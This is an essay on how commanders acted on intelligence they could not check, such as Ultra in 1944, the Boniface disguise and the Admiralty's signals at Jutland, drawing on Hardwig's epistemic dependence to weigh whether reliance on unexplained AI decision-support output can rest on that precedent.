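# Commanders' reliance on opaque sources, instruments and staff as a precedent for AI

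## What does it mean to command on information you cannot check?

Military commanders regularly approve action on information they cannot check. Some of it comes from spies or code-breakers whose involvement they are not told about, some from machines whose workings they could not describe, and some from specialist officers with training they lack. Armies have long depended on such information and have made rules for doing so. This dependence is now also used to argue that if commanders properly relied on sources, instruments and staff they could not inspect, then perhaps they may rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system that nobody can fully explain. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the older dependence involved.

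An episode from Normandy in 1944 shows most of what is involved in commanding on information you cannot check. It comes from a synthesis of reports by American intelligence officers, now in the records of the US National Security Agency. A wing of the 9th Tactical Air Command had captured a German fighter pilot, who said his unit flew from a field near a town called Essay. The wing's intelligence officer knew of an airfield called Lessay but none called Essay, so he recommended bombing Lessay at once. When the recommendation reached the command's headquarters, an officer there remembered a deciphered German message that put a fighter unit on landing grounds at Essay and nearby Lonrai. He also knew from the same source that Lessay was trenched and ploughed. Headquarters advised the wing to leave Lessay alone, and reconnaissance aircraft went to photograph the area the prisoner had described.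 They found Essay, Lonrai and a third strip, Barville, which the deciphered messages had not yet mentioned. The next day aircraft attacked all three fields.

The wing's intelligence officer was not cleared for Ultra, the Allied intelligence from deciphered high-grade enemy signals. He had a prisoner's statement, an airfield on the map that seemed to fit it, and advice from above to forget that airfield. The advice was right, but he could not be told the best reason for it because of security rules.

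### How an approval travels

The commander decides, and answers for success or failure. The intelligence officer (in American usage, the G-2 at an army headquarters and the A-2 at an air headquarters) gathers what is known about the enemy and tells the commander what it means. The rest of the staff work out what the force can do and turn the commander's decision into orders. Their specialists often give their view in a staff estimate, a written judgement of the situation that helps the commander decide.

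The US Seventh Army's pursuit through southern France, which the NSA synthesis also describes, followed the same sequence. Two days after the landings of August 1944, Ultra showed the Germans withdrawing. The commanding general had to decide how far he could chase them, and whether they would strike his right flank from the Maritime Alps and threaten his supply lines. Intelligence staff found no sign in Ultra of anything but defence on that flank, and he decided to pursue. His headquarters changed the order of unloading so that fuel and vehicles came first, and sent an infantry division to reinforce a task force already deep in the German rear. The two forces blocked the escape route at Montélimar. The German Nineteenth Army fought its way out but lost all its heavy equipment.

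At each handover, people received the result without most of the working behind it. The men unloading ships got a new order of priority. The general was told that there was no sign of German preparations for an attack. That was harder to judge than a positive report, because it was worth something only if such preparations would have shown up in radio traffic. An instructor's notes on a wartime course for US intelligence officers, which the NSA declassified in 2014, warn that signals intelligence is useless against an enemy who keeps radio silence, and that armies with good telephone lines may use little radio. The general could ask about that, but he could hardly have assessed the answer by himself.

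### Three ways a result can be closed to its user

Here, a result is opaque if its user cannot see or follow how it was produced. Opacity has several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Security rules sometimes keep a pilot or junior headquarters from learning where information came from and through whose hands it passed. The US War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which covered the Pacific and Asia, forbade anyone to disclose Ultra as the source when briefing pilots. It told briefing officers to credit some other source whenever practicable, so a pilot might be given a false one. Orders to uncleared headquarters had to leave out the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, and the name of any ship or unit, if Ultra alone had revealed it. Another set of security rules, also declassified by the NSA, banned intelligence summaries from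 mentioning the source of information obtained by field interception.

The instructor's notes explain the reason with a case from 1943. American code-breakers in North Africa read a German message in a low-grade code that gave the time and place of an attack on the US 1st Division's sector. Because time was short, the warning went to the threatened units by radio in an insecure system. The attack failed. According to the notes, the Germans then drastically revised the low-grade codes, which had been a prime source of Allied intelligence throughout the campaign. The instructors left their students to decide whether it was better to stop the attack and lose the source or to suffer the setback and keep it.

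A withheld origin would be easy to understand if disclosed, and one sentence would have explained it to the officer in Normandy. A technical mechanism may remain opaque even when the user is told about it. A gunner may know that a fire-control computer, which works out where to aim to hit a moving target, produced his numbers and still have no idea how. Direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal, was a milder case at the intelligence course. Nobody hid the method from the students, who toured the plotting room. Yet according to the notes, many senior intelligence officers had wrong ideas of its accuracy and often expected pinpoint locations. Their trust was poorly calibrated, meaning that it did not match how often the method proved right.

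The remaining cause is the commander's lack of expertise. A supply officer's estimate may involve no secrets or machinery. The commander can read every line and still be unable to tell whether the reasons are good, because judging them takes years of experience moving supplies.

An officer can know the source of a report and still be unable to tell how a particular detail in it was produced. The officers who handled Ultra at field headquarters were cleared for it and knew exactly what it was, but the NSA synthesis records a small complaint from them about map references in messages from Hut 3, the section at the British code-breaking centre that served the commands. They could not tell whether a reference came from the original German text or was an informed guess by a Hut 3 adviser, so they did not know whether to accept it outright or test it against their knowledge of the ground.

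A result may be opaque to the commander but not to everyone in the chain, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone else can see inside it. At Hut 3, the officer who remembered the message knew why Lessay was the wrong target. A fire-control computer has designers, and a supply estimate has an author whose colleagues could go through it line by line.

### Hardwig on believing what others have the evidence for

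*Epistemic Dependence*, a much-cited paper by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), concerns laymen and scientists and never mentions war, but its account also fits the commander's position. Hardwig argued that, contrary to the usual view, a person can have good reason to believe a claim without having evidence for it, where evidence means anything that counts towards establishing the claim's truth. If one person has the evidence, and a second person has good reason to think that the first has made the necessary inquiry, then the second also has good reason to believe the claim.

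Hardwig admitted that this is an odd sort of reason, because it adds nothing to the case for the claim itself. The German message made it likely that fighters were at Essay, and the wing's confidence in headquarters did not make it any more likely. He concluded that a chain of people relying on one another is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, since an appeal to authority cannot establish that a claim is true.

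Hardwig described four degrees of the layman's dependence on experts. The layman has not made the inquiry; he is not competent to make it, and perhaps never could be; he cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence; and he may not even understand it. Hardwig thought the layman's belief could be rational even at the fourth degree. Otherwise, he argued, most beliefs in any complex culture would count as irrational, and the culture's members would become less rational as its knowledge grew. The officer at the wing was only at the first degree, since he could have understood the message if anyone had shown it to him. A general reading a supply estimate may be at the third.

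A layman who cannot check an expert's claim has a few options short of redoing the work. He can raise objections, though in Hardwig's view the expert has to judge whether they are any good. He can ask other experts about this one, but that only lengthens the chain of people he relies on. He can also refuse to defer because of something about the expert, who may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, refuse to admit a mistake, or be bowing to pressure from colleagues. Hardwig observed that these suspicions matter more to a layman than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument and will find the bias. If the experts disagree, the layman should suspend belief or settle the matter on some admittedly non-rational basis. That advice suits a general less well than a reader of physics journals, because a general who waits has also made a decision.

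Events often show a commander quickly whether a source was right, a check that Hardwig says little about. When the US Ninth Army was preparing to take Brest, its Ultra officer reported that estimates of the garrison from other sources were 50% too low. Within a week a count of prisoners proved him right, and according to the NSA synthesis, Ultra always had a receptive audience there afterwards. One success is a thin record, but it is relevant to whether a commander should believe the source next time, and it can be confirmed without understanding cryptanalysis.

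Hardwig's main example, a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, complicates the idea of a chain of reliance that ends with an expert. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five geographic groups then divided the analysis. Hardwig reported that many of the paper's authors would not know how a given number in it was arrived at, and that no one person could have done the experiment. Someone held the evidence for each part of the result but nobody held all of it, so even the experts may each be able to check only a piece.

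On an old view, a person knows something only if he has the evidence for it himself. A commander who acts on a report of hidden origin is then trusting someone, perhaps very sensibly, but does not know that the report is true. Hardwig rejected this view because it would mean that much of science is not knowledge, and he offered two alternatives. Either a person can know things vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding, or the community is the knower, so that a member may say "we know" but not "I know".

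Ben Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects Hardwig's premise that the layman has no evidence. Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) proposes a way for belief on trust to ground knowledge, which would remove the contrast. The underlying difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is what reason a hearer has to take a speaker's word, given that speakers can lie, err or express themselves badly. Some philosophers answer that the hearer needs no positive reason as long as nothing counts against the speaker, while others require independent grounds for thinking the speaker reliable. Military practice leans towards the second answer, as when someone sent an aircraft to look at Essay.

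### The argument from precedent

The argument from precedent is the claim that acting on unexplained AI output is acceptable because commanders properly acted on other things they could not check. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Commanders have properly acted on results that were opaque to them: reports of hidden origin, firing solutions from machines they did not understand, and staff estimates they could not have worked out.
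2. What made this proper was that certain other conditions held, such as a good record, independent confirmation (agreement from a source that does not share the first source's likely errors) or a responsible person who stood behind the result. The commander's own ability to follow how the result came about was not among them.
3. The output of an AI system that nobody can fully explain is opaque to the commander in the same way, and conditions of the same sort can hold for it.

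Therefore a commander may properly act on unexplained AI output when those conditions hold.

The argument that AI is one more opaque aid depends on all three premises, and different evidence bears on each. The word "properly" in the first premise is a judgement on particular decisions, and a decision that turned out well may still have been a bad one. The second premise is a claim about why the old practice was acceptable, and its list of conditions is open to dispute. If the list should also require that someone somewhere could see inside the result, defenders of the argument have more to prove about AI. Hardwig's requirement about where a chain must end is one reason to think the list should include this condition.

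An opponent of the argument has to show a difference in kind, meaning that AI removes a condition that made the older dependence acceptable and that nothing can replace that condition. It isn't enough to point out that AI is new, or that armies may come to rely on it heavily. The wing in Normandy had lost something important, since its intelligence officer could not ask where the advice came from. But this was not a difference in kind, because photographs replaced what was lost. They confirmed the target independently of the German message, and anyone at the wing could examine them.

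Depending more heavily on opaque reports is not in itself a difference in kind. A commander who used to approve one such report a day and now approves a hundred relies more on other people's work, and his mistakes may do more harm. But if each report still has a record behind it, a second source to compare it with and someone who can explain how it was produced, every condition that justified the first approval also justifies the hundredth. Growth can, however, remove a check. Suppose a decision-support system, software that analyses information or proposes options for a human who decides, named targets faster than anyone could send aircraft to photograph them. Commanders would lose that independent confirmation. The objection would rest on this loss, not on the number of targets, and the loss would be a difference in kind only if no other check could replace the photographs.

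## What did commanders who used Ultra know about where it came from?

The photographs of Essay settled the argument only because an officer at headquarters had read a deciphered German message and knew where to send the aircraft. About thirty American officers in Europe did similar work, linking the code-breakers with the armies. The generals they served knew that the intelligence came from broken German ciphers. Most people below those generals did not, and the officers had to let them benefit from the intelligence without revealing its source.

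### From Enigma to the front

An American tactical air command once received a message that the Germans had a large number of vehicles in woods near Marburg. Several people handled such a message before it reached an American headquarters, and it could have been lost at any step.

The historian Harold Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, described the early steps in producing Ultra. Operators had to pick out the relevant transmission from thousands on the German airwaves every day, many of them too weak to carry far beyond Germany. Code-breakers then had to work out how the Germans had set their cipher machine, Enigma, whose rotors and plugs allowed an enormous number of arrangements. Finally, somebody had to interpret the text and decide who should hear of it. Early in the war the code-breaking often took too long. Code-breakers did not find the setting for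 a message of 26 October 1939 until 17 January 1940. By the Tunisian campaign it could be very quick. Rommel's plan for his attack at Medenine reached Montgomery, his British opponent, the evening before the battle, at about the time it reached Rommel's own superior.

In an agreement of June 1943 with the War Department (1943), the British took the main responsibility for German and Italian military and air ciphers, and the Americans took the Japanese ones. Each side promised to share everything it learned. An American general in France therefore got his Ultra from Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. According to *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a postwar study by the US Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), Hut 6 at Bletchley worked on the Enigma traffic of the German army and air force, while Hut 3 repaired the deciphered text and sent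 it out. Hut 3 reported facts and left estimates of the enemy to others.

The signal went by radio, in a special cipher, to a Special Liaison Unit at the American headquarters. These detachments were largely British and answered to Bletchley's director rather than to the American general. Liaison units with armies had to use the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each page of key only once, although cipher machines were available elsewhere. The NSA synthesis of the American officers' reports includes complaints that the same number of people could handle at least three times as much traffic with a machine, and that bad weather garbled the pad messages more. One officer who had worked with both thought the arrangement was the wrong way round, because armies at the front needed speed most.

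The unit normally delivered messages four times a day and brought urgent ones over at once. An American officer signed for each message. When he had finished with it, he destroyed it or returned it to the unit for destruction.

### The Ultra representative

This officer was the Ultra representative. In *Letter from G.C. Marshall to General Eisenhower*, General George Marshall (1944), the US Army's chief of staff, set out the representative's duties, which were to evaluate Ultra, present it in usable form to the commander and the cleared members of his staff, help combine it with intelligence from other sources, and advise on how to act on it without endangering the source.

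About 28 officers served as Ultra representatives with commands in Europe at one time or another. Only two were regular soldiers. Most were lawyers, and the rest included teachers, reporters, an engineer and a corporate executive. One of them, Captain Gardner, was a Columbia law graduate who had worked as a solicitor at the Department of the Interior, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The system owed much to Telford Taylor, who was at first the only American at Bletchley, according to Defense Media Network. Representatives trained at Bletchley before joining their commands, and Hut 3's staff taught them its conventions, methods and capabilities. Some later thought they had also needed more military background. One would have liked combat experience, and several who served with air commands regretted knowing so little about German ground units.

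At the front, the representative worked in a guarded tent or van that only cleared officers could enter, and he kept his maps on folding boards that locked together. He worked under the command's intelligence chief but was only on loan to the command, and most representatives thought this helped them enforce the security rules on officers who outranked them. Representatives used false titles such as "GAF Specialist" (for the German Air Force) and "Russian Liaison". Colleagues wondered what they did all day, and at several commands the mystery led to jealousy and hard feelings.

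A commander who doubted an item could therefore ask the representative, who had seen how Hut 3 worked and also read prisoners' statements, agents' reports and the results of photography. The representative could also be wrong. One warned that it was easy to lose touch with the other sources and, out of inertia, to let Ultra take the place of analysing them. An officer called Luard told an American visiting the Mediterranean commands that Ultra could mislead an inexperienced user as often as enlighten him.

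### Who was in the picture

New security rules for Ultra in Europe, which USCIB reprinted, took effect on 1 April 1944. Normally nobody below the headquarters of an army could receive it. At an army, the commander, his chief of staff and the heads of intelligence and operations could receive it, along with any extra intelligence officers the commander approved. Each officer cleared for Ultra, known as a recipient, had to be told what it was, or "properly initiated into the nature of the source". He read the regulations and signed a form saying he understood the penalties for breaking secrecy. If he left the post he lost his access, and his superiors were supposed to avoid sending him anywhere the enemy might capture him. Until the end of 1943 the British had passed such material off as agents' reports, and Churchill's private name for it, "Boniface", was meant to suggest a master spy.

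Recipients also read in the rules that Ultra "can be regarded as reliable" and that they could act on it within the security regulations. Ultra was reliable in the sense that the Germans really had sent the messages, but it was less certain that they would do what the messages said. In 1941 the British General Wavell knew from Ultra that Rommel had orders not to attack in North Africa before May, but Rommel attacked in March. For a while the British had to wonder whether the Germans had discovered that their messages were being read and were using this to deceive them.

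In a later essay, *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch argued that experience of this kind taught users when they could take a signal at face value. It helped to know who had sent it. Göring could be relied on never to understate what his air force could do, and Rommel never to exaggerate his resources. A new recipient could not get this knowledge from the words "regarded as reliable" and had to learn it over time or from someone who already knew.

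Most recipients heard Ultra at a briefing of 15 to 30 minutes, usually at a fixed hour each morning, just before or after the ordinary intelligence briefing. The representative covered the past day's important signals. A few representatives found at first that they had to put on a show to hold their audience. During the day recipients could come to his office to read the messages themselves and discuss them.

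Not all commanders who used Ultra knew where it came from, but Field Marshal Alexander knew both its source and whose hands it had passed through. Sixteen officers at his headquarters in Italy received Ultra. Each day, uncleared officers left after the nine o'clock staff meeting, and the rest stayed to hear the intelligence chief, Brigadier Airey, assess the material. Very few of the recipients outside the intelligence staff, a group that included Alexander, ever saw an original message. Alexander could see anything he wanted and had considerable experience with the material, but he relied on Airey to interpret it.

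Knowing the source could still change a commander's mind. In late 1944, ordinary intelligence gave many signs that the Germans might attack Allied airfields. The general commanding the 9th Tactical Air Command wanted to respond by attacking the German air force first. According to the NSA synthesis, it took Ultra to persuade him to fly dawn patrols over his own bases and to post combat pilots with the anti-aircraft crews to help identify enemy aircraft. When German fighters came over two of his airfields on New Year's morning, Allied aircraft were already in the air and occupied them until more squadrons could take off.

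The representatives thought Ultra was mainly useful for showing which of the many other reports to believe, as it had at Brest. After the Germans lost the Saar triangle, open sources led most people to believe that two German armies had practically ceased to exist, but Ultra prepared the American army group commander for the new defensive lines that soon appeared. In the fighting for the Colmar pocket, agents kept reporting large German forces. Ultra contradicted them, and the US Seventh Army stayed largely intact for its next offensive.

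Ultra helped in all ten examples the synthesis gives of its use. The examples come from officers whose whole job was Ultra, so they are little help in judging how often it misled people.

### What recipients could not see

Even officers cleared for Ultra were not told everything, as the complaint about map references showed. The officers who complained needed only a mark in the text to distinguish what the Germans had said from what someone at Bletchley had added.

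Wording also caused trouble. A British adviser at Hut 3 once stated that a fuel depot "disposed of" a certain amount of fuel, meaning that it had the fuel available. Some of the American representatives missed this, and an American reader could easily have thought the fuel was gone.

Hut 3 chose which signals went to which command, and recipients also had no direct way of knowing what it had decided not to send them. Army headquarters received little about other fronts. One representative with a tactical air command objected strongly, saying that his general was always interested in the wider situation and that he himself could have worked with more confidence if he had known more about it. His junior colleague at the same headquarters thought the service "more than adequate". Several others were also satisfied, but they were the ones who received good summaries from the headquarters above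 them.

### Cover

Commanders had to use Ultra without revealing it to anyone outside the circle of recipients. They usually relied on cover, a second and less secret source that could plausibly explain an action Ultra had prompted. The 1944 rules did not allow any risk to the source for a momentary tactical advantage. Commanders could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed until they had also sent out air or land reconnaissance.

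The Marburg message went straight to the air command's chief of staff and its intelligence officer, who ordered a reconnaissance flight that included the area. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles in the woods. Fighter-bombers already nearby changed course and attacked, and by the end of the day the airmen claimed more than 400 vehicles destroyed, including tanks and armoured cars. The fighter-bomber pilots needed to know only that another pilot had spotted the vehicles.

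The rule was meant to protect the source, but it also gave the commander independent confirmation. If the Germans had moved off overnight, the reconnaissance pilot would have found empty woods. The US Third Army also had independent confirmation before it attacked the Siegfried Line, the German frontier defences. Its staff collected the positions of German battle headquarters from Ultra, and prisoners and aerial photographs confirmed them before the bombers went in.

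Other kinds of cover did not help confirm the intelligence. In March 1945 the German commander in the west refused to let one army group have all the ammunition from two factories, because they were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the whole western front. The Allied air forces had known about the factories but had not realised how much they mattered. When the representative at the US 9th Air Force showed the decrypted message to the director of operations, he immediately decided to destroy the factories, and they were destroyed within hours. The air force also bombed two or more similar targets nearby as cover. Those raids could mislead the Germans, but they could not have shown whether the message was right.

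USCIB's list of approved cover methods includes "manufactured" reports from secret agents. An uncleared officer who read one would have believed in a source that did not exist. Staffs in Italy seem to have been more careful. When Ultra showed that a German division was moving up to the front, they could cite photographs or a prisoner as evidence of the move only if that evidence really existed. Otherwise they might write that the enemy had lost heavily in the area and that reinforcements were likely, then name five divisions that could be on the way, including the right one. Once ordinary intelligence confirmed the move, they could report it openly.

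American submarine commanders in the Pacific received specific information about targets without being told its source. The messages often contained American slang to ward off suspicion about where the information came from, and only one or two officers on each boat saw them.

The representative also read the ordinary intelligence summaries before they went down to the corps, the next level below an army, and struck out or corrected passages that he knew from Ultra to be wrong. One representative, whose army was for a time under British command, also wrote his own annexes. In them he reviewed the situation using only those ordinary reports that he knew to be correct, and included pieces of Ultra as if they were speculation or his own reasoning. The corps staffs got better summaries as a result, but they could not tell that somebody had already sorted the evidence for them.

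### The wrong source got the credit

The sorting made the ordinary sources look better than they were. According to the representative at the 9th Air Force, the staff who studied German radio traffic had noticed that whenever German jets were flying, conventional fighters were also in the air well behind the lines, for no obvious reason. Ultra showed that the fighters were protecting the jets as they took off and landed, and the radio staff could then publish this as a "guess". Direction finding could place a German air unit in a particular area, but it could seldom distinguish between airfields that were close together. Ultra often supplied the name of the field, which the staff presented as another accurate "guess".

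The US Navy did much the same in the Atlantic. Its commanders at sea received estimates of German submarine positions that were supposedly based on direction finding, and the Navy in general credited its success to excellent direction finding. This disguise may partly explain the instructors' complaint that senior officers expected pinpoint locations from direction finding, since some of the best fixes those officers had seen really came from Ultra.

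An uncleared officer could also overestimate how much confirmation he had. If a summary cited prisoners, photographs and radio analysis that all agreed, he might reasonably have taken them for three independent sources. But a representative might have left out the prisoners who disagreed, and the radio analysts might have had help from Ultra. The conclusion was probably more accurate than the listed sources alone could have made it, so he would have been right to rely on it. His mistake would have been to then trust the same kinds of sources as much in a theatre where Ultra had nothing to add.

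The French First Army, which fought under the American Sixth Army Group, shows how trust could grow when a user knew nothing of the source. No French officer there was cleared for Ultra. When Ultra produced something urgent for the French, the Ultra representative at the army group and a colleague could usually put together a roughly correct story from agents' reports and air reconnaissance. Otherwise the French received only the army group's estimates of the enemy. The Americans kept putting the Germans opposite at about a quarter of the French army's strength, while the French thought they were four times as strong. The French protested indignantly for about six months, but the representative reported that they then began to have a fair degree of confidence in American estimates.

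By then the French were judging the estimates on their record, without knowing about the source or the disguise. That supports the idea that a user can sensibly come to trust something without seeing inside it, although it took half a year. However, the people who wrote the estimates knew exactly what they were based on and could correct them. One French liaison officer, a Major de Chiselle, probably guessed what was going on in the locked room that the generals visited every day, but the representative thought him too much of a gentleman to ask.

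The intelligence officer of the US XXIV Corps in the Pacific wanted to see and evaluate all the Ultra himself, and said so forcibly during the three weeks when his corps was doing nearly all the fighting. The Ultra officer with the corps predicted that corps staffs would oppose any policy that left them with only a "vague operational message version". Their objection was reasonable, because disguised orders left out names and times that would have helped a corps commander judge how far to rely on them. After the war USCIB concluded that the rules had been sound and had allowed the fullest operational use of the intelligence. Its main concern was protecting such sources, though, and someone at a corps headquarters might have judged the balance between secrecy and use differently.

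Most of the uncleared officers learned what they had been relying on only about thirty years later. Gustave Bertrand, a French officer who had worked on Enigma with the Poles and the British, published an account in 1973, but it was in French and few people in Britain or America noticed it. *The Ultra Secret*, by the former RAF officer F. W. Winterbotham, made the secret widely known the next year. Parts of the attachment to Marshall's letter are still blacked out in the copy at the Eisenhower Presidential Library.

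## What went wrong when commanders were not told how good a source was?

The French First Army came to trust American estimates because they kept coming from the same headquarters and proving right. Such a record helps only readers who can tell which new reports come from the same source. If someone changes or removes a report's label, to protect the source or just to shorten a summary, the reader may judge the report by another source's record, or by none. In the argument from precedent, a good record is part of what justified acting on opaque results, so it matters how easily a commander can lose track of which record applies.

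### What a reader loses with the label

A reader who knows where a report came from can judge how far to trust it by asking how often the source has been right, whether it was in a position to know this particular thing, who interpreted the report on its way to him, and whether a second report that agrees with it came from a different source. Without that information, he will probably go by whatever label is left and by how well the report fits what he already thinks. He will then put too little trust in true reports that carry a poor source's name and too much in false ones that fit his expectations.

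An invented example shows how much a source's reliability can affect a commander's decision. Suppose an admiral must guess which of three routes an enemy fleet will take home. He puts the chance of the southern route at 60%, and of the northern and eastern routes at 20% each. Then he gets a report that the enemy is heading east. Its source is right 95% of the time, and otherwise names one of the two wrong routes at random. The admiral can use Bayes's rule to update his estimates. He multiplies his original figure for each route by the chance that the source would report "east" if the enemy were taking it. This gives 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 for east, 0.60 × 0.025 = 0.015 for south and 0.20 × 0.025 = 0.005 for north. East makes up 0.19 of a total of 0.21, or about 90%, so he should turn east.

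If an identically worded report comes from a source that is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.10 for east, 0.15 for south and 0.05 for north. South is still the most likely, at 50%, so the commander should hold his course.

If the commander's reports come equally often from the good source and the poor one, and he cannot tell them apart, he would put the chance that the enemy is heading east at about 57% each time. That figure is well calibrated overall, because the enemy would be heading east in about 57% of such cases. But it is too low for every report from the good source and too high for every report from the poor one.

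### Reports from "Boniface"

The British practice of passing Ultra off as agents' reports risked making their own officers trust it too little. Churchill's name for it, "Boniface", was meant to mislead the Germans, but the disguise could mislead a British officer just as well. Spies are often wrong, so an officer who thought he was reading a spy's report had good reason to be careful.

It is harder to show that anyone lost a battle because of this. Anthony Cave Brown made that claim in *Bodyguard of Lies*, his book on wartime deception. According to Bowen's review, the book says the British Eighth Army suffered its initial defeat in North Africa because nobody could tell its commander that the intelligence about Rommel's coming attack was absolutely accurate. Bowen thought the book's main outlines were sound but found many errors of detail.

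The historian Harry Hinsley's account of the desert war, in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), leaves little room for Cave Brown's explanation. He writes that Rommel drove the British back twice in the first half of 1942. The January attack surprised them, but the codebreakers had been unable to read the German army's Enigma since early December. Before the May attack, Ultra gave a month's notice of roughly when Rommel would move, but nothing about how. Until midway through that battle, army messages took at least a week to decipher. Knowing exactly what Ultra was would have made a general surer of the date in May, but it would not have told him Rommel's plan.

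Hinsley also attributed the neglect of early Ultra to a lack of secure ways to send the material to the front and of people who knew how to use it. Deutsch put the number of deciphered messages at roughly 1,000 during the Norwegian campaign of 1940 and 5,000 during the campaign in the west, and neither campaign seems to have gone much differently as a result. Even in the summer of 1942, when commanders in the Middle East had better intelligence than any force in any other land campaign of the war, they took some time to become good at handling it.

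Disbelief in a supposed spy cannot explain the British decision over Greece in early 1941 either, since Churchill, at least, knew that "Boniface" was really Ultra. Ultra first confirmed and then replaced the reports of agents and attachés about the German build-up there. Hinsley thought it might have shown that no force the British could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack, but they decided, "for various reasons", to take no account of it. Commanders also needed enough troops to act on a report they trusted. That May, the codebreakers deciphered full details of the German plan to invade Crete in good time. The defenders inflicted such heavy losses that, according to Bowen, Hitler lost faith in airborne warfare, but they still lost the island.

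The Boniface disguise was dangerous, but it is easy to blame it for failures that had other causes. The Battle of Jutland, in the First World War, is a better test because the signals and their times survive, and the admiral later explained what he would have done with the signals he never saw.

### The call sign at Jutland

Codebreakers made the Battle of Jutland possible. Room 40, the British Admiralty's code-breaking section, could read German naval wireless using German codebooks captured early in the war. On 30 May 1916 its decrypts showed that the German High Seas Fleet was about to sail. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe had the whole Grand Fleet at sea by half past ten that night, before the Germans had left harbour.

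According to Naval Gazing's *Codebreaking and Jutland* (2022), Room 40 deciphered messages but had no real part in interpreting them for operations. Rear Admiral Henry Oliver, the chief of the war staff, decided what to send to the fleets. Room 40 had a very accurate idea of German strength, but the Admiralty, afraid of compromising the source, would not let it check the intelligence reports that went to Jellicoe. He therefore overestimated by three the number of powerful new ships the Germans had with them when he sailed.

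Around noon on 31 May Thomas Jackson, the Admiralty's director of operations, came to Room 40 and asked where direction finding placed the call sign DK. The codebreakers told him it was at Wilhelmshaven, the German base, and he left. They knew that Vice Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the German fleet, used DK in harbour and handed it over to a shore station when he sailed, so that British direction finders would go on hearing it from the same place. But Jackson had asked only about the call sign, so they did not tell him this. He had not encouraged anyone to volunteer more. He had visited Room 40 only twice before, once to complain about a sharp edge on a box of decrypts and once to say how pleased he was that a change of German key had stopped the decrypts.

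Jackson passed the answer to Oliver. According to *Decryption and Intelligence*, a page made for the battle's centenary, the Admiralty told Jellicoe at 12.48 that the German flagship still seemed to be in the Jade, the bay off Wilhelmshaven. Oliver added in the signal that a lack of air reconnaissance had apparently delayed the Germans. Jellicoe chose an economical speed. About three hours later his battle cruisers, under Vice Admiral Sir David Beatty, sighted the German ones, and Scheer was at sea close behind them. Jellicoe was still some way off, and his slow approach had lost him daylight that he badly needed.

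Oliver had told Jellicoe what kind of source he was using, since the signal attributed the position to "Directionals", meaning direction finding. The bearings were correct, because somebody at Wilhelmshaven was transmitting as DK. But the staff had wrongly turned "DK" into "flagship", and nobody reading the signal at sea could see that they had done so. The Ultra officers who could not tell German map references from Hut 3's guesses had a milder form of the same problem. The NSA's *Jutland Memoir* lists the call sign among the faulty analysis of the day, which is a little unfair to the analysts, who understood the call sign but were not asked what it meant.

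One more sentence from Room 40 would almost certainly have led Jellicoe to steam faster, but how he would have used the extra daylight is guesswork.

### A correct signal the same night

By nightfall Jellicoe had put his fleet between the Germans and their bases, and he meant to fight again at dawn. Scheer had three ways home: north around Denmark and through the Baltic, south along the Frisian coast, or south-east past Horns Reef, off the Danish coast. Jellicoe thought the southern route was the most likely and steered south. Scheer made for Horns Reef and broke through the rear of the British formation in the dark.

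Room 40 read Scheer's orders within an hour of his sending them. At 10.41 pm the Admiralty signalled to Jellicoe that the German battle fleet had been "ordered home at 9.14 p.m.", and gave its speed and a course a little east of south-south-east. The message was correct, but Jellicoe kept going south after he saw it late that night, perhaps not until after midnight.

Historians have given different reasons for this, which lead to different answers about what would have helped Jellicoe. *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland* (Wavell Room, 2019), by the retired American intelligence analyst Ralph Hitchens, gives an explanation that follows a 2008 article by Jason Hines. The Admiralty rewrote decrypts to look like direction-finding reports whenever it could, because Britain's ability to locate transmitters was no great secret. Long experience at sea had taught Jellicoe that direction finding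 was unreliable, and he took the signal for another such report. Like the admiral in the invented example, he judged an excellent source by the record of a poor one.

The disguise was thin, though, because nobody can learn from a bearing on a transmitter that a fleet has been ordered home, or at what time. Jellicoe also knew that the Admiralty was reading German messages. Two months earlier he had told Beatty that he was asking for a special cipher so that the Admiralty could send a handful of senior officers the enemy's dispositions without giving away how much it knew. Hitchens found Jellicoe's misjudgement inexplicable.

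*Decryption and Intelligence* puts more weight on the Admiralty's recent mistakes. Jellicoe had already received the false report about the German flagship. At 10.45 pm he was sent a position for the rear of the German line that was actually the position of his own flagship at the time stated. Room 40 had deciphered the message correctly, but the German officer who sent it had misjudged his position by about ten miles.

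If this is why Jellicoe ignored the later signal, he judged it by the record of everything the Admiralty had sent him. That record included a staff officer's bad inference, a German navigator's error and Scheer's own orders to his fleet. These deserved quite different degrees of trust, and Jellicoe could have told them apart only if the Admiralty had explained where each one came from. A general label such as "from decrypts" would not have been enough, because the false position at 10.45 pm also came from a decrypt. He needed to know that that position was a junior commander's reckoning after a day of battle.

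A correspondent in The Spectator argued instead that the signal was of little use to anyone. It gave Scheer's course and speed, but Jellicoe was unsure of Scheer's position and had been misinformed about it, so he would have plotted the course from the wrong starting point. On this view, the Admiralty's more serious omission was Scheer's correct position, since telling Jellicoe that the signal was a deciphered order would not have shown him where the Germans were going.

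In another message, sent just after nine, Scheer had urgently asked for airships to reconnoitre Horns Reef early the next morning. Room 40 had deciphered the request by 10.10 pm, but the Admiralty never sent it on. Jellicoe later called it "practically a certain indication of his route". According to Wavell Room, the operations staff saw no way to pass it off as the result of direction finding. Naval Gazing suggests that Oliver may have gone for a nap and left Jackson in charge.

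Room 40 passed 16 decrypts to the operations staff that night, and the staff sent three of them to Jellicoe. One German order told the destroyer flotillas to assemble with the main fleet at Horns Reef at four in the morning. According to *Decryption and Intelligence*, even the version that the operations staff received left out the words "with our main fleet".

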